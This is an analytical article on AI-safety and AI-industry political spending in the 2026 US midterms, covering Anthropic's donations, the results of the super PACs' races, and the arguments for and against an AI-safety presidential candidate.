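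On July 21, Anthropic gave another $20 million, for a total of $40 million. Anthropic (2026) says that both donations are only for education and policy work, and that neither can go toward influencing the election of a candidate for "federal, state, or local office." This restriction is broader than the one in the April statement, which mentioned only federal elections.

Some accounts confuse personal donations with Anthropic's corporate money. Citation Needed calls the network "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic" and lists $3,154,900 under the company's name, but that is exactly the amount Amodei and five employees gave personally. Anthropic's corporate money is a large part of the nonprofit's budget, but under the company's own terms none of it should be in the super PACs.

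The restriction's practical effect is limited because Public First Action can use Anthropic's money for polling, staff and policy advertisements and save other donors' money for elections. Under the tax rules, education spending also increases the amount a nonprofit can spend on politics. One that spends $40 million on education can spend nearly $40 million on politics and still keep politics below half. The $24.3 million that went to the super PACs is well within that limit. Critics can fairly argue that Anthropic's gifts made more campaign advertising possible, even though Anthropic did not pay for it.

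### The dispute over hidden donors

In April, Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors had reached the super PACs. The nonprofit had sent them that much, and none of it could have come from Anthropic, the nonprofit's only publicly known donor. By autumn, the same reasoning gave a figure of $24.3 million.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Cohen defended the structure, saying it "seems pretty standard." Such arrangements are common in Washington, though in April Transformer knew of no other AI-related nonprofit sending money to super PACs. Common practice is also a weak defense for a group that had put "Accountability and Transparency" at the top of its own list of AI policy issues.

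A better defense of anonymity is that it can protect donors who work at AI companies. Carson told CNBC that the donors include employees of OpenAI and Google, and someone at OpenAI might reasonably not want colleagues to know about a gift to opponents of the company's president. Still, some employees of both companies gave to the Public First super PAC under their own names. The defense is also weak for donors who are rich and independent, and nobody outside the group can tell how much of the money came from such donors.

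Transformer conceded that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes. AI companies' disclosures help outsiders judge whether a model is dangerous, while donors' names help voters spot corruption. A group could sincerely care about AI companies' disclosures without caring much about donors' names. But in both cases someone with power is asking for the public's trust, and disclosure helps people check whether that trust is deserved.

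Leading the Future discloses more about its donors than Public First does. Its super PACs name them, though the network also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that can keep its own donors secret. It is less clear where Leading the Future's money goes. On May 5, Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, filed an FEC complaint against American Mission and Think Big. The group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* accuses them of paying for goods and services through shell companies to conceal their spending. If true, this would break the law, whereas no one has shown that Public First's structure is illegal. But a voter who wants to know who is behind an advertisement will find Public First harder to trace.

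Carson could not easily pass this criticism on to others, because he co-founded the nonprofit, leads the super PAC that received most of its transfers, and often speaks for both.

### Is Anthropic buying favorable rules?

Critics also say that Anthropic wants regulation to hold back competitors, and that Amodei is hypocritical to warn about dangerous AI while building ever more capable models, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). Amodei and the company say their concern is genuine.

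Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes a broader complaint that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It lists Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz among a small group of companies, executives and investors that have given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the midterms. It argues that when an industry's biggest companies fund both sides of the debate about regulating it, they drown out everyone else. On this view, a contest between Anthropic's allies and OpenAI's allies leaves the public out even if one side wants what most voters want. The report describes the giving as an effort to elect sympathetic candidates, which fits Amodei's personal gift but not the restrictions on Anthropic's corporate gifts.

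Anthropic answered the charge of self-interest in its February announcement. It said that good regulation means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less," and that transparency rules should cover only developers of the most powerful models. That would spare small rivals the cost of complying. By July it also wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, including any of its own.

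This is a fairly good answer on safety testing. Companies that use regulation against competitors usually want rules that small firms can't afford to follow, and Anthropic's proposals would exempt those firms. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over OpenAI or Google if it already does more of the required testing than they do, but it would also accept real limits on its own products.

The answer is less convincing for China policy. Anthropic and Public First both favor export controls on advanced chips, and Anthropic also wants action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both policies have serious security arguments behind them, but they would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors while requiring Anthropic to give up very little.

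The money's effect on policy is uncertain. Ian Vandewalker, an expert on political money at New York University's Brennan Center, told The Texas Tribune that lawmakers will probably listen to an industry that spends heavily, and that they may be afraid to anger it. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the super PACs were mostly supporting candidates who already agreed with them. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," Roberts said. He added that new members may have little influence over which policies Congress adopts.

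## What the network's spending achieved in the 2026 midterms

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First supported won seats in November 2026, compared with 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future supported. NDTV Profit gave these figures on November 7, when two of Leading the Future's races were still too close to call. One was in Mississippi, where it supported the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith. PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026) reported four days later that she had lost to her Democratic challenger. NDTV Profit did not name the other race, so Leading the Future's final total could be 41 or 42.

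On these numbers, Leading the Future did much better with less money. It spent at least $54 million, while Public First says it spent more than $63 million. But Leading the Future put much of its money behind candidates who were going to win anyway, so the individual races are a better guide to what each network achieved.

In July, Carson told CNBC that Public First would spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms. Seventeen congressional candidates is far short of that, even allowing for some state races. Almost a quarter of the $63 million went to one candidate, Alex Bores, who lost a primary in June.

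### Alex Bores in New York

Bores, the state assembly member behind the RAISE Act, was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Including other groups that favor AI safeguards, spending in his favor reached $19 million, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. The two networks spent far less on any other race. Sledge found that they had reported spending $50.7 million on all the year's primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

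One of Leading the Future's attacks on Bores had little to do with AI rules. According to Transformer, the network criticized him for having worked at Palantir, the data analysis company. The attack made sense in a Manhattan Democratic primary because Palantir works for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, even though Leading the Future had itself taken money from a Palantir co-founder. Bores said he had quit over the ICE contracts. POLITICO then reported that he had kept Palantir stock until January 2026, three months into his campaign.

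Micah Lasher, another Democratic state legislator, won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had been the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million supporting him. So Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but he would probably have lost anyway.

The result also did little for the network's policy aims. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios noted in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Leading the Future had spent $8 million, but the district was still going to send a supporter of AI regulation to Congress.

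Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." Calvin is on Bores's side of the argument, and he doesn't mention the $19 million. If Bores did rise that far, the ads supporting him may have helped as much as anger at the ads attacking him. Nobody can separate the two effects, because the attacks also prompted much of the supporting money.

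Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks both networks were mainly sending a signal to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to show them that leading a push for regulation without the industry's input would make them a target, while Public First wanted to show that it would support anyone who did so.

A cautious legislator could instead conclude from the race that it is safer to vote for AI safeguards and let someone else write them. Bores led the work on the bill, faced an $8 million campaign against him, and lost even though more than twice that amount was spent in his favor. Lasher, who co-sponsored the same bill but faced no such campaign, won. That lesson would not help the network much, because it needs members of Congress who will champion safeguards.

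The race did Leading the Future more harm afterwards. It angered many OpenAI employees, which helps explain why Greg Brockman withheld his second $25 million. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself in mid-October and said he would not give again. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First lost its most expensive race, but the donations that followed strengthened its finances relative to its opponent's.

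### Foushee, Rutinel and Wiener

The case that Public First changed the result is stronger in North Carolina. Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, faced a primary challenge in March from Nida Allam, who ran to her left. Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC that Carson leads, spent $1.62 million supporting Foushee, and she won narrowly. That much advertising could plausibly have decided a close House primary, though incumbents usually win primaries without such help.

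Foushee co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI, and her party won control of the House in November. After the election, she promised to regulate AI chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI. She is a useful ally for the network to have kept, because it wants a federal law.

But Allam probably would not have been worse on AI. Progressive Democrats are among the industry's harshest critics. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said after the election that the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Public First probably kept an experienced member with an AI post in office instead of a newcomer who would have voted much the same way.

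Manny Rutinel's victory in Colorado's 8th district had more to do with AI. Rutinel was an architect of the state's AI law and made his support for regulation central to his campaign. He unseated the Republican Gabe Evans in one of the few competitive general elections that Public First entered. The network spent $600,000 against Evans, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). You Can Push Back, a super PAC focused on AI regulation and funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, had also spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in his primary.

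Rutinel's victory is therefore some evidence that a candidate can win a swing district while campaigning on AI safeguards. It is weaker evidence that Public First's money mattered, because Democrats unseated Republicans across the country that night, often without the network's help.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also won a House seat. Public First transferred $3 million to a separate committee supporting him, according to the UA.News article *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. The transfer may explain part of the gap between Public First's own total and its federal filings, because the other committee would report any advertising it bought.

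Public First may have gained expertise in the House from Rutinel and Wiener, who had both written AI laws before running for Congress and did not need persuading. Few House members have drafted an AI bill and defended it against industry lawyers, and two who have could do more for regulation than a dozen who only vote for it. But both will be first-term members with little control over which bills reach the floor.

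### The Republicans

According to Citation Needed's October count of federal filings, 67 percent of Public First's reported spending supported Democrats and 28 percent supported Republicans. Most of the rest opposed Republicans in their primaries, and the network reported no spending against Democrats.

Its Republican candidates did badly in November. These are the ones with a known result on whom it spent the most, along with Senator Pete Ricketts, who received a smaller sum in his primary:

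| Republican | Race | Network's spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | Texas 35th district | $1.5 million | Lost to Johnny Garcia |
| Celeste Maloy | Utah 3rd district | $999,000 | Won |
| Rhett Marques | Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 | Lost to Shomari Figures |
| Scott Singer | Florida 25th district | $857,000, plus $740,000 against a Republican rival | Lost to Jared Moskowitz |
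| Pete Ricketts | Nebraska Senate | $263,000 | Won |

The spending on Maloy is the easiest of these to justify because she won and has introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks, which is close to what Carson wants from federal testing.

The effect of the spending on De La Cruz's race is much harder to judge. Texas Republicans had redrawn the 35th district, around San Antonio, to win it, and Trump would have carried it by more than 10 points in 2024. State Republican leaders had John Lujan, a centrist local lawmaker, in mind for the seat. Trump instead endorsed De La Cruz the day before early voting began in the primary, according to Texas Public Radio's *Bexar County Sheriff’s Deputy Johnny Garcia captures San Antonio’s new ‘whole enchilada’* (2026). Public First's Republican super PAC promoted De La Cruz with the Trump-friendly advertising described earlier.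 On his campaign website, he supported export controls on chips and better security at AI labs, both priorities of the network, but he also promoted AI and crypto development.

Outside groups spent more than $27 million on the Texas race, and Public First supplied about a twentieth of that. The network was one of many groups trying to win the seat for Republicans, and it probably had little effect on the result.

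In Florida, the industry's network, Leading the Future, spent over $300,000 in the primaries supporting Moskowitz, the Democratic incumbent. Carson's network, Public First, spent almost $1.6 million to help Singer win the Republican nomination. Moskowitz beat Singer and kept the seat, so a Democrat would see that Carson's network had helped choose Moskowitz's opponent while the industry's network had supported him.

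Some of the Republicans also had thin or awkward records on AI. When Public First began spending on Alexandra Mealer, a House candidate in the Houston area, she had said little about AI beyond promoting American dominance in technology. The group told Transformer that Mealer and Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat it also supported, had privately expressed "strong views".

Mealer's public views differed from Carson's. In a statement to The Texas Tribune, she called for uniform national rules and said she looked forward to helping the Trump administration turn its AI framework into law. Carson had condemned that framework, which would override state AI laws. By mid-March the network had spent about $234,000 on her. She may have told Public First something more encouraging in private, but voters and other politicians had no way of knowing it.

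The network has a sound reason to support Republicans, since a contested bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats won't have that many after the midterms. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that anyone serious about regulation needed a broad coalition, and Public First would agree. An AI safety group that worked only with Democrats would have trouble passing anything and might make Republicans more hostile to the cause. The strategy could still be right even though many of the first candidates lost, but so far the spending has won the network few Republican allies in Congress.

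### Why the win rates mislead

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied, had a poor record despite its high win rate. After the election, a spokesman said it had supported winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

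Leading the Future also padded its record with easy wins. In the Texas primaries in March, it spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, two Republicans endorsed by Trump. Both won more than half the vote and avoided a runoff, so neither race was close. They would probably have won even if Leading the Future had spent only a few hundred dollars.

Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. A sure winner's victory doesn't show that the money changed the result, but the spending can still be useful because a new member may remember who helped.

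Public First took more risks at that stage. Its three Texas candidates all went to runoffs, and Foushee's race was close. By July it had still won 10 of the 11 races it had entered, while Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of the 26 primaries already decided. In November Public First's win rate dropped to 10 of 17, as several of its primary winners lost to Democrats. The drop is much more likely due to the network's support for Republicans in a terrible year for the party than to a loss of influence over AI policy in four months.

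The November results are also a poor test of the AI networks' spending because little of it went to contested general-election races. Sledge compared federal filings with independent race ratings and found that such races had received only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending. The analysis came out five days before the election, so late spending may have raised the share a little. Still, a count of the two networks' winning candidates on November 3 would mostly cover races the networks had already left or never needed to enter.

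Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thinks the companies underestimated how much the public disliked AI and data centers. By this account, the networks left competitive races because their help had become embarrassing. This explanation fits Leading the Future better than Public First, since a super PAC calling for safeguards had less to fear from voters angry at the industry.

According to UA.News, Leading the Future considered primaries a better use of its money because it could build candidates' name recognition and shape their approach to AI early. This is plausible, since the primary usually decides who goes to Congress in a safe district, and far fewer people vote in it than in the general election. Spending little in November would then have been sensible, but it would also make the high win counts even weaker evidence of what the spending achieved.

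Leading the Future's largest exception was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million in the final weeks trying to keep Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, in office. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Carson told POLITICO that the result showed "being pro-data center can't help you."

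He may be right, but the race can't prove it. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), and Mississippi was their eighth Senate gain (ABC News, *Democrat Colom flips Mississippi Senate seat*, 2026). Republicans lost in many places for many reasons. If Carson uses the national swing to explain why Public First's candidate lost in Texas, he must also accept that it explains part of Graham's defeat and part of Rutinel's victory.

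Carson also called the midterms "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," according to NDTV Profit. This overstates the result, since at least 41 of the industry network's candidates are going to Congress, though some of them may be little help to it. Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, was one of the candidates Leading the Future spent the most on, at about $1.1 million according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. After the election he called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids." In Florida the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship, and he then came out for state AI regulations that its donors oppose.

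Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear industry spending. That would be good for AI regulation, but it would also make Public First less important, because lawmakers who already fear voters need less persuasion from a super PAC on the same side.

Leading the Future has a large advantage that election results don't measure, because it mainly needs to stop or weaken bills. An AI law has to pass the House and Senate and survive a possible veto, so a few dozen members who are mildly grateful to the group could help delay a bill or win concessions. Public First needs lawmakers who will do the harder work of getting a bill passed, so its ten winners would have to be unusually committed and effective to have as much influence.

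Public First was not the only group spending on its side. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that activists launched in June to counter the industry, spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary. It also spent more than $1 million against Republican Aaron Flint in Montana and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. All three candidates lost. The alliance spent another $300,000 supporting Gomez's challenger, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Challengers rarely unseat an incumbent of their own party, and her victory may be more striking than any result Public First can claim. Carson would share credit for the year's victories with a group that, unlike Public First, has no record of helping Republicans.

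### What Carson could use, and what rivals would use against him

In a Democratic primary, Carson could say that he helped organize the opposition to Leading the Future before most politicians had heard of it. Its donors make good opponents for a Democrat. According to Miller and colleagues, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes over the election cycle and the Brockmans gave $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans. Carson could tell voters that he took on Trump's technology donors and that his side helped elect Rutinel and Wiener to Congress. Either might be a valuable supporter, though members of Congress don't always endorse the people who helped elect them.

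Carson could also point out that his network reported no spending against Democrats. This is true as of the October filings, but it would not satisfy Allam's supporters, because advertising for one candidate in a two-way contest hurts the other even if it never mentions her.

The Foushee race could hurt Carson more with progressives because he led the super PAC that paid for the advertising. He would have to explain why a group founded to stop wealthy donors from buying policy spent $1.62 million to protect an incumbent from a challenger on the left. Sledge writes that observers had seen the AI super PACs as successors to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, whose spending in Democratic primaries many progressives resent. Carson could reasonably answer that Foushee was already working on AI regulation and that experience matters, but this probably wouldn't satisfy voters who object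 to super PACs choosing between Democrats at all.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale in Texas, where Jobs and Democracy had spent nearly $150,000 by mid-March supporting Allred against Julie Johnson, a sitting Democratic congresswoman. Johnson had also called on Congress to regulate AI, and she criticized Allred for using a campaign chatbot that she said was spreading misinformation. A rival might ask why an AI safety group supported the candidate who used the chatbot.

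The Republican spending would probably trouble a wider range of Democrats. If De La Cruz, Marques and Singer had all won, Democrats would have three fewer House seats. An opponent could air the Trump-friendly advertisement for De La Cruz and say that Carson's network paid for it. The $808,000 the network spent supporting Republican Kevin Hern for the Senate in Oklahoma, where Carson once ran for the Senate as a Democrat, would make matters worse.

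Carson has three possible replies. He could say that Chris Stewart ran the Republican super PAC, but its money came mostly from the nonprofit that he and Stewart founded, so this would sound like an excuse. He could say that much of the spending was in Republican primaries, where no Democrat was on the ballot. That is a fairly good defense of the spending on Marques and against Singer's Republican rival, though the winners still faced Democrats later. His third reply, that no AI law will pass without Republican votes, is his best one and the real reason for the policy. It would require him to tell Democratic voters that he thought a better chance of an AI law was worth some risk to their majority.

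Lasher may have shown Carson's rivals a simpler way to attack him. On the night he beat Bores, Lasher told the two AI companies behind the spending that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He then promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. Another Democrat could likewise run for president supporting strict AI rules while refusing help from both networks. Carson could support the same rules, but because he co-founded one of the networks, he would find it much harder to claim independence from their money.

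## Why some AI safety donors want a presidential candidate

The donors encouraging Carson to run think AI could soon become so important to voters that his obscurity would matter less. POLITICO reports that large AI safety donor groups are leading the effort to persuade him, which the news site Puck first reported. One person familiar with his conversations with donors was "90% confident" that AI would be "deeply salient" in the election, and thought Carson was probably the best placed in the current field to use the AI safety community's money.

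That community has a lot of money, partly because many of its members worked in AI before the industry boomed. Some say they are "not capital constrained," meaning they have more money than good ways to spend it. POLITICO noted that Anthropic's planned stock market listing could make some of them even richer.

Many of the people encouraging Carson identify as effective altruists, who tend to accept long odds if the possible gain is large enough. By this reasoning, a campaign with a 1 percent chance of success is worth supporting if success would be worth more than a hundred times what the campaign costs.

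The donors have not published their reasoning, but people in the same movement have discussed the idea of a presidential candidate since 2023 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites popular with people who worry about AI. Their posts are the best available guide to the case for a candidate, though the donors may not agree with all of it.

### From public worry to presidential power

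*AI Risk US Presidental Candidate*, a short post from 2023, made the first version of the proposal, which was to run someone in the 2024 election to make the danger from AI a respectable subject. Its author didn't expect to win, but hoped other candidates would "engage with it a little." By early 2025, the LessWrong user harfe had suggested in *harfe's Shortform* running a 2028 candidate on a platform of "notkilleveryoneism," forum slang for stopping AI from killing everyone.

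Herd (2026) makes the fullest argument in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*. Herd thinks the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it more as it takes jobs and causes accidents, so caution about AI will probably be part of the next presidential campaign. A president who was sincerely worried could then slow development and force companies to take safety measures.

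McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election. McGuire admits that this sounds absurd to most people, since AI policy played no part in the 2024 election and was missing from Gallup's latest list of voters' top issues.

This prediction would come true only if AI caused visible trouble before the primaries and voters blamed AI for it. One commenter told Herd that job losses would become an argument about immigration and work visas, and that hacking affects too few people to decide many votes. Herd conceded that the post should have been more conditional, but he compared the present to January 2020, when few people foresaw how quickly opinion about COVID would change. He also pointed out that voters' top concerns vary widely. In the poll the commenter cited,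 only 7 percent named immigration, so AI could reach that level without preoccupying most voters.

Carson needs somewhat more than this. If AI becomes a leading issue because people are losing their jobs, they may prefer a candidate with a better jobs plan than Carson's, which is the weakest part of his program.

Herd's claim about presidential power is stronger. The executive branch can act much faster than Congress, and Herd notes that the government moved quickly against Anthropic's models once it saw them as a security risk. Presidents can also restrict chip exports, or use the Defense Production Act to make companies hand over information about their models. President Biden used the act this way in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

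A president could do a lot, but the next one could undo it. Carson's plan, with its permanent examiners and minimum standards, would need a law, and winning the White House would not give him the votes in Congress to pass it.

The argument also depends on when the most important decisions about AI will come. Herd cites forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, has much of its probability of arriving in the presidential term from 2029 to 2033. The next president may take office too late to make those decisions if AGI comes before then, and the 2028 election is just one of several that matter if it comes a decade later. POLITICO reports that some people in Carson's donor community think AI might kill or enslave humanity before November 2028. Anyone who takes that seriously should want to influence the politicians already in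 office, and a presidential campaign is a slow way to do that.

### What a losing campaign could gain

Hardly anyone in these discussions expects a safety candidate to win. One commenter on Herd's post read the prediction markets as giving the top 10 to 20 contenders at least an 80 percent chance of producing the next president. That leaves at most 20 percent for everyone else, and Carson's share of it must be very small.

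Supporters therefore put more weight on changing what the other candidates promise. Herd expects nearly every nominee to sound cautious about AI in the general election, so the primaries are the time to find out who means it. He also thinks politicians tend to come to believe what they say in public, and that the advisers they hire to write an AI policy will influence them. A rival who copied one of Carson's policies for tactical reasons might end up sincerely supporting it.

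This would be a gain only if the rival would not have moved anyway. In August 2026, many possible candidates still seemed to need pushing. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that about half of those it asked about Senator Bernie Sanders's position did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg.

On September 8, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a single post on X, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives." Within a day, at least 22 elected leaders responded by calling for legislation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). Several were likely presidential candidates, including Representative Ro Khanna, who wanted criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. Carson might still persuade rivals to make more detailed commitments, but some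 are already calling for legislation without pressure from him.

Debates would give Carson his best chance to press the other candidates. He could ask Newsom in front of millions of people whether the government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, and a vague answer would be embarrassing. But he would have to qualify first, and WKMS's *As he eyes presidential run, Beshear's dark money group reports $892K haul* (2026) explains that the Democratic National Committee now requires debaters to denounce super PAC and dark money spending on their behalf. That would make it hard for his donors to openly use such spending, which is their main advantage.

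A campaign would also collect volunteers, small donors and email addresses, which could help later candidates for Congress. With enough of a following, Carson might bargain with the eventual nominee for a policy or a job. Delegates would help him most in bargaining, but he would probably fall short of the 15 percent of the vote needed to win any.

The chance of a job in the next administration may be a weaker reason for Carson to run than it seems. He has already been a senior official under a Democratic president and runs a well-known AI policy group, so the next Democratic president might well appoint him even if he didn't run. Running could even hurt his chances if he spent a year attacking the eventual winner.

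### How it could backfire

A very poor result for Carson could convince politicians that voters don't care about AI. This would be a bad inference, because voters might pass over Carson while supporting another Democrat with similar policies, but opponents of regulation would encourage it. *Consider supporting Alex Bores* quotes the Bores campaign as saying that Leading the Future's founders wanted to "make an example" of Bores. Carson could give them a second example even if they spent nothing to oppose him.

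However, politicians could easily explain away a Carson defeat. He is little known and has been out of elected office for two decades, and his network spent millions on Republicans. The more obvious these weaknesses are, the less politicians could infer about AI as a political issue from his defeat. harfe had the slightly different worry that a bad campaign could make the danger itself "look silly." That depends more on how Carson campaigns than on how many votes he gets. He usually talks about testing and liability, which would make him harder to ridicule than a candidate who talked mainly about extinction.

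Several forum members worry more about partisanship. Someone replying to the 2023 proposal warned that AI safety could become "super associated with one party." One of Herd's commenters thought a candidate would do harm by even mentioning AI safety in a speech, because they would be doing it to score points against the other side. Herd answered that candidates in a primary are mostly trying to beat members of their own party. He also wanted advocates to focus on conservatives, to keep the issue balanced.

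Running one candidate in each party, as harfe had suggested, might reduce this risk. Carson would be only the Democratic candidate, and his run could do more damage than someone else's because ARI and the Public First network both depend on working with Republicans. Republican legislators who now accept help from these groups might hesitate if the groups' best-known leader appeared in Democratic presidential debates. Carson could resign from both groups, but people would remember the connection.

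The last drawback is that the money and people could be used elsewhere. Donors who really have more money than they can use would lose little by spending some of it on Carson, and the legal cap on direct donations means none could give his campaign much anyway. Experienced staff are scarcer, and so is Carson's time, since he would have to stop lobbying Congress just as a new Democratic majority started writing AI bills. One critic of Herd's post argued that working to elect a good leader two years from now is worse than political action today, such as lobbying for liability laws.

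One of the forum proposals argues against this view of lobbying. It cites research by political scientist Amy McKay, who found that it takes 3.5 lobbyists in favor of a new proposal to offset one against it. This is a good reason to value a president who can act alone, but it helps the case for Carson less because his plan has to get through Congress, where the same disadvantage applies.

### An example with invented numbers

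A rough calculation with entirely made-up numbers shows how these gains and losses trade off. Suppose electing a president who makes AI safety a top priority, instead of a typical one, is worth 100 points.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that AI becomes a major issue, as POLITICO's source believes. If it does, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the eventual president adopts a strong safety policy without Carson's help. If his campaign would change the outcome in a third of the other 40 percent of those cases, his chance of making the difference is 0.9 × 0.4 × ⅓, or 12 percent.

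| Effect of the campaign | Chance | Value if it happens | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carson becomes president | 0.5% | +100 | +0.5 |
| He changes the eventual president's policy | 12% | +20 | +2.4 |
| He wins a useful post or concession | 5% | +5 | +0.25 |
| Politicians conclude that voters don't care | 20% | −3 | −0.6 |
| AI safety becomes partisan | 5% | −20 | −1.0 |
| Money and staff are lost to other work | 100% | −0.5 | −0.5 |

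The total is +1.05, so the campaign looks worthwhile. If Carson had no chance of winning, the total would still be +0.55. Doubling the risk of partisanship to 10 percent would reduce the total to about zero.

Raising only the chance that the eventual president would have adopted a strong policy anyway, from 60 percent to 85 percent, lowers Carson's chance of making the difference from 12 percent to 4.5 percent and the total to −0.45.

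In this example, the value of a run depends mostly on whether the other candidates would respond to a big issue without Carson, although his supporters mostly argue about whether AI will be one. The more voters care about AI, the more reason every Democrat has to adopt a strong policy. A safety candidate is therefore most useful if voters care enough about AI for rivals to copy the candidate's policy, but not so much that they would have come up with it themselves. Carson could also be useful if all the candidates promised something and only he knew which promises were empty.

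### Start smaller, or persuade someone else

Some people who liked harfe's idea thought a presidential race was the wrong place to begin. In March 2025, one of them argued on LessWrong that advocates should test their support in smaller contests before entering one they could not risk losing. The writer said advocates did not know who their voters were, which messages worked or how opponents would attack, and could learn this only by running real campaigns. The writer thought the 2026 midterms would be a good place to start.

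The movement has more or less followed this advice. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that Bores raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign in October 2025, apparently a record for a House candidate, after LessWrong posts urged readers to donate. In the midterms, the movement lost in Manhattan and won in Colorado and California. But Bores, Rutinel and Wiener were all state legislators who had local supporters and had passed laws. The movement learned from their races how to help politicians who already had a base, but Carson would have to build one across the country.

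Timing is another problem, because an unknown candidate needs more time than a famous one. If Carson is going to run, he can't wait long to see whether AI becomes a major issue. When someone proposed an informal contest in mid-2027 to choose a single safety candidate, harfe replied that this was too late. Andrew Yang had entered the 2020 race in 2017, and the first debates took place in June 2019.

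Herd does not favor a candidate like Carson. When a commenter doubted that anyone could find a politician who already took AGI seriously and get them elected president in two years, Herd agreed that recruiting such a person was "not a good strategy." He would rather take the arguments to candidates who could win and show them how the arguments could help them. Some activists have started doing this by recruiting volunteers in early primary states to question candidates of both parties about AI.

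Unlike a Carson campaign, this approach works in both parties, costs little, and doesn't end if one candidate does badly. Its weakness is that a candidate can easily put off a volunteer at a town hall with a friendly answer, while an opponent on the debate stage can keep asking. The two approaches could also work together, but Carson's rivals would be less likely to listen sincerely to volunteers who were known to support him.

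### The proposal to draft Dustin Moskovitz

The movement's other well-known candidate is Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, the software company Asana and Coefficient Giving, one of ARI's funders. *Americans For Moskovitz* asks people to sign a petition urging him to run. Its author thinks that none of the leading candidates would champion AI safety and that only one or two presidential terms may remain before AGI. Before Moskovitz spends money on a campaign, a petition would also be a cheap way to find out whether anyone wants him to run.

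Commenters were mostly unconvinced. One called "co-founder of Facebook" a bad backstory for a presidential candidate. The author replied that Moskovitz left in 2008, but another reader said voters would still connect him with Mark Zuckerberg, and effective altruism with the FTX fraud. That reader also asked whether Moskovitz had shown any skill at meeting voters, and suggested he would do better as an adviser. The author didn't point to any such skill, but praised Moskovitz's competence and empathy and said he would at least make a decent "AI czar," a White House official in charge of AI policy.

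Others doubted that Moskovitz was cautious enough. One commenter said that he had helped fund both OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had helped start the race he now worries about. He also hadn't signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The author answered that Moskovitz did sign a statement that year about the risk of extinction from AI, had since commented favorably on pausing, and gained nothing personally from his foundation's stake in Anthropic. Another reader asked why the candidate shouldn't be Sanders, the most famous politician on their side, and was told that Sanders was probably too old.

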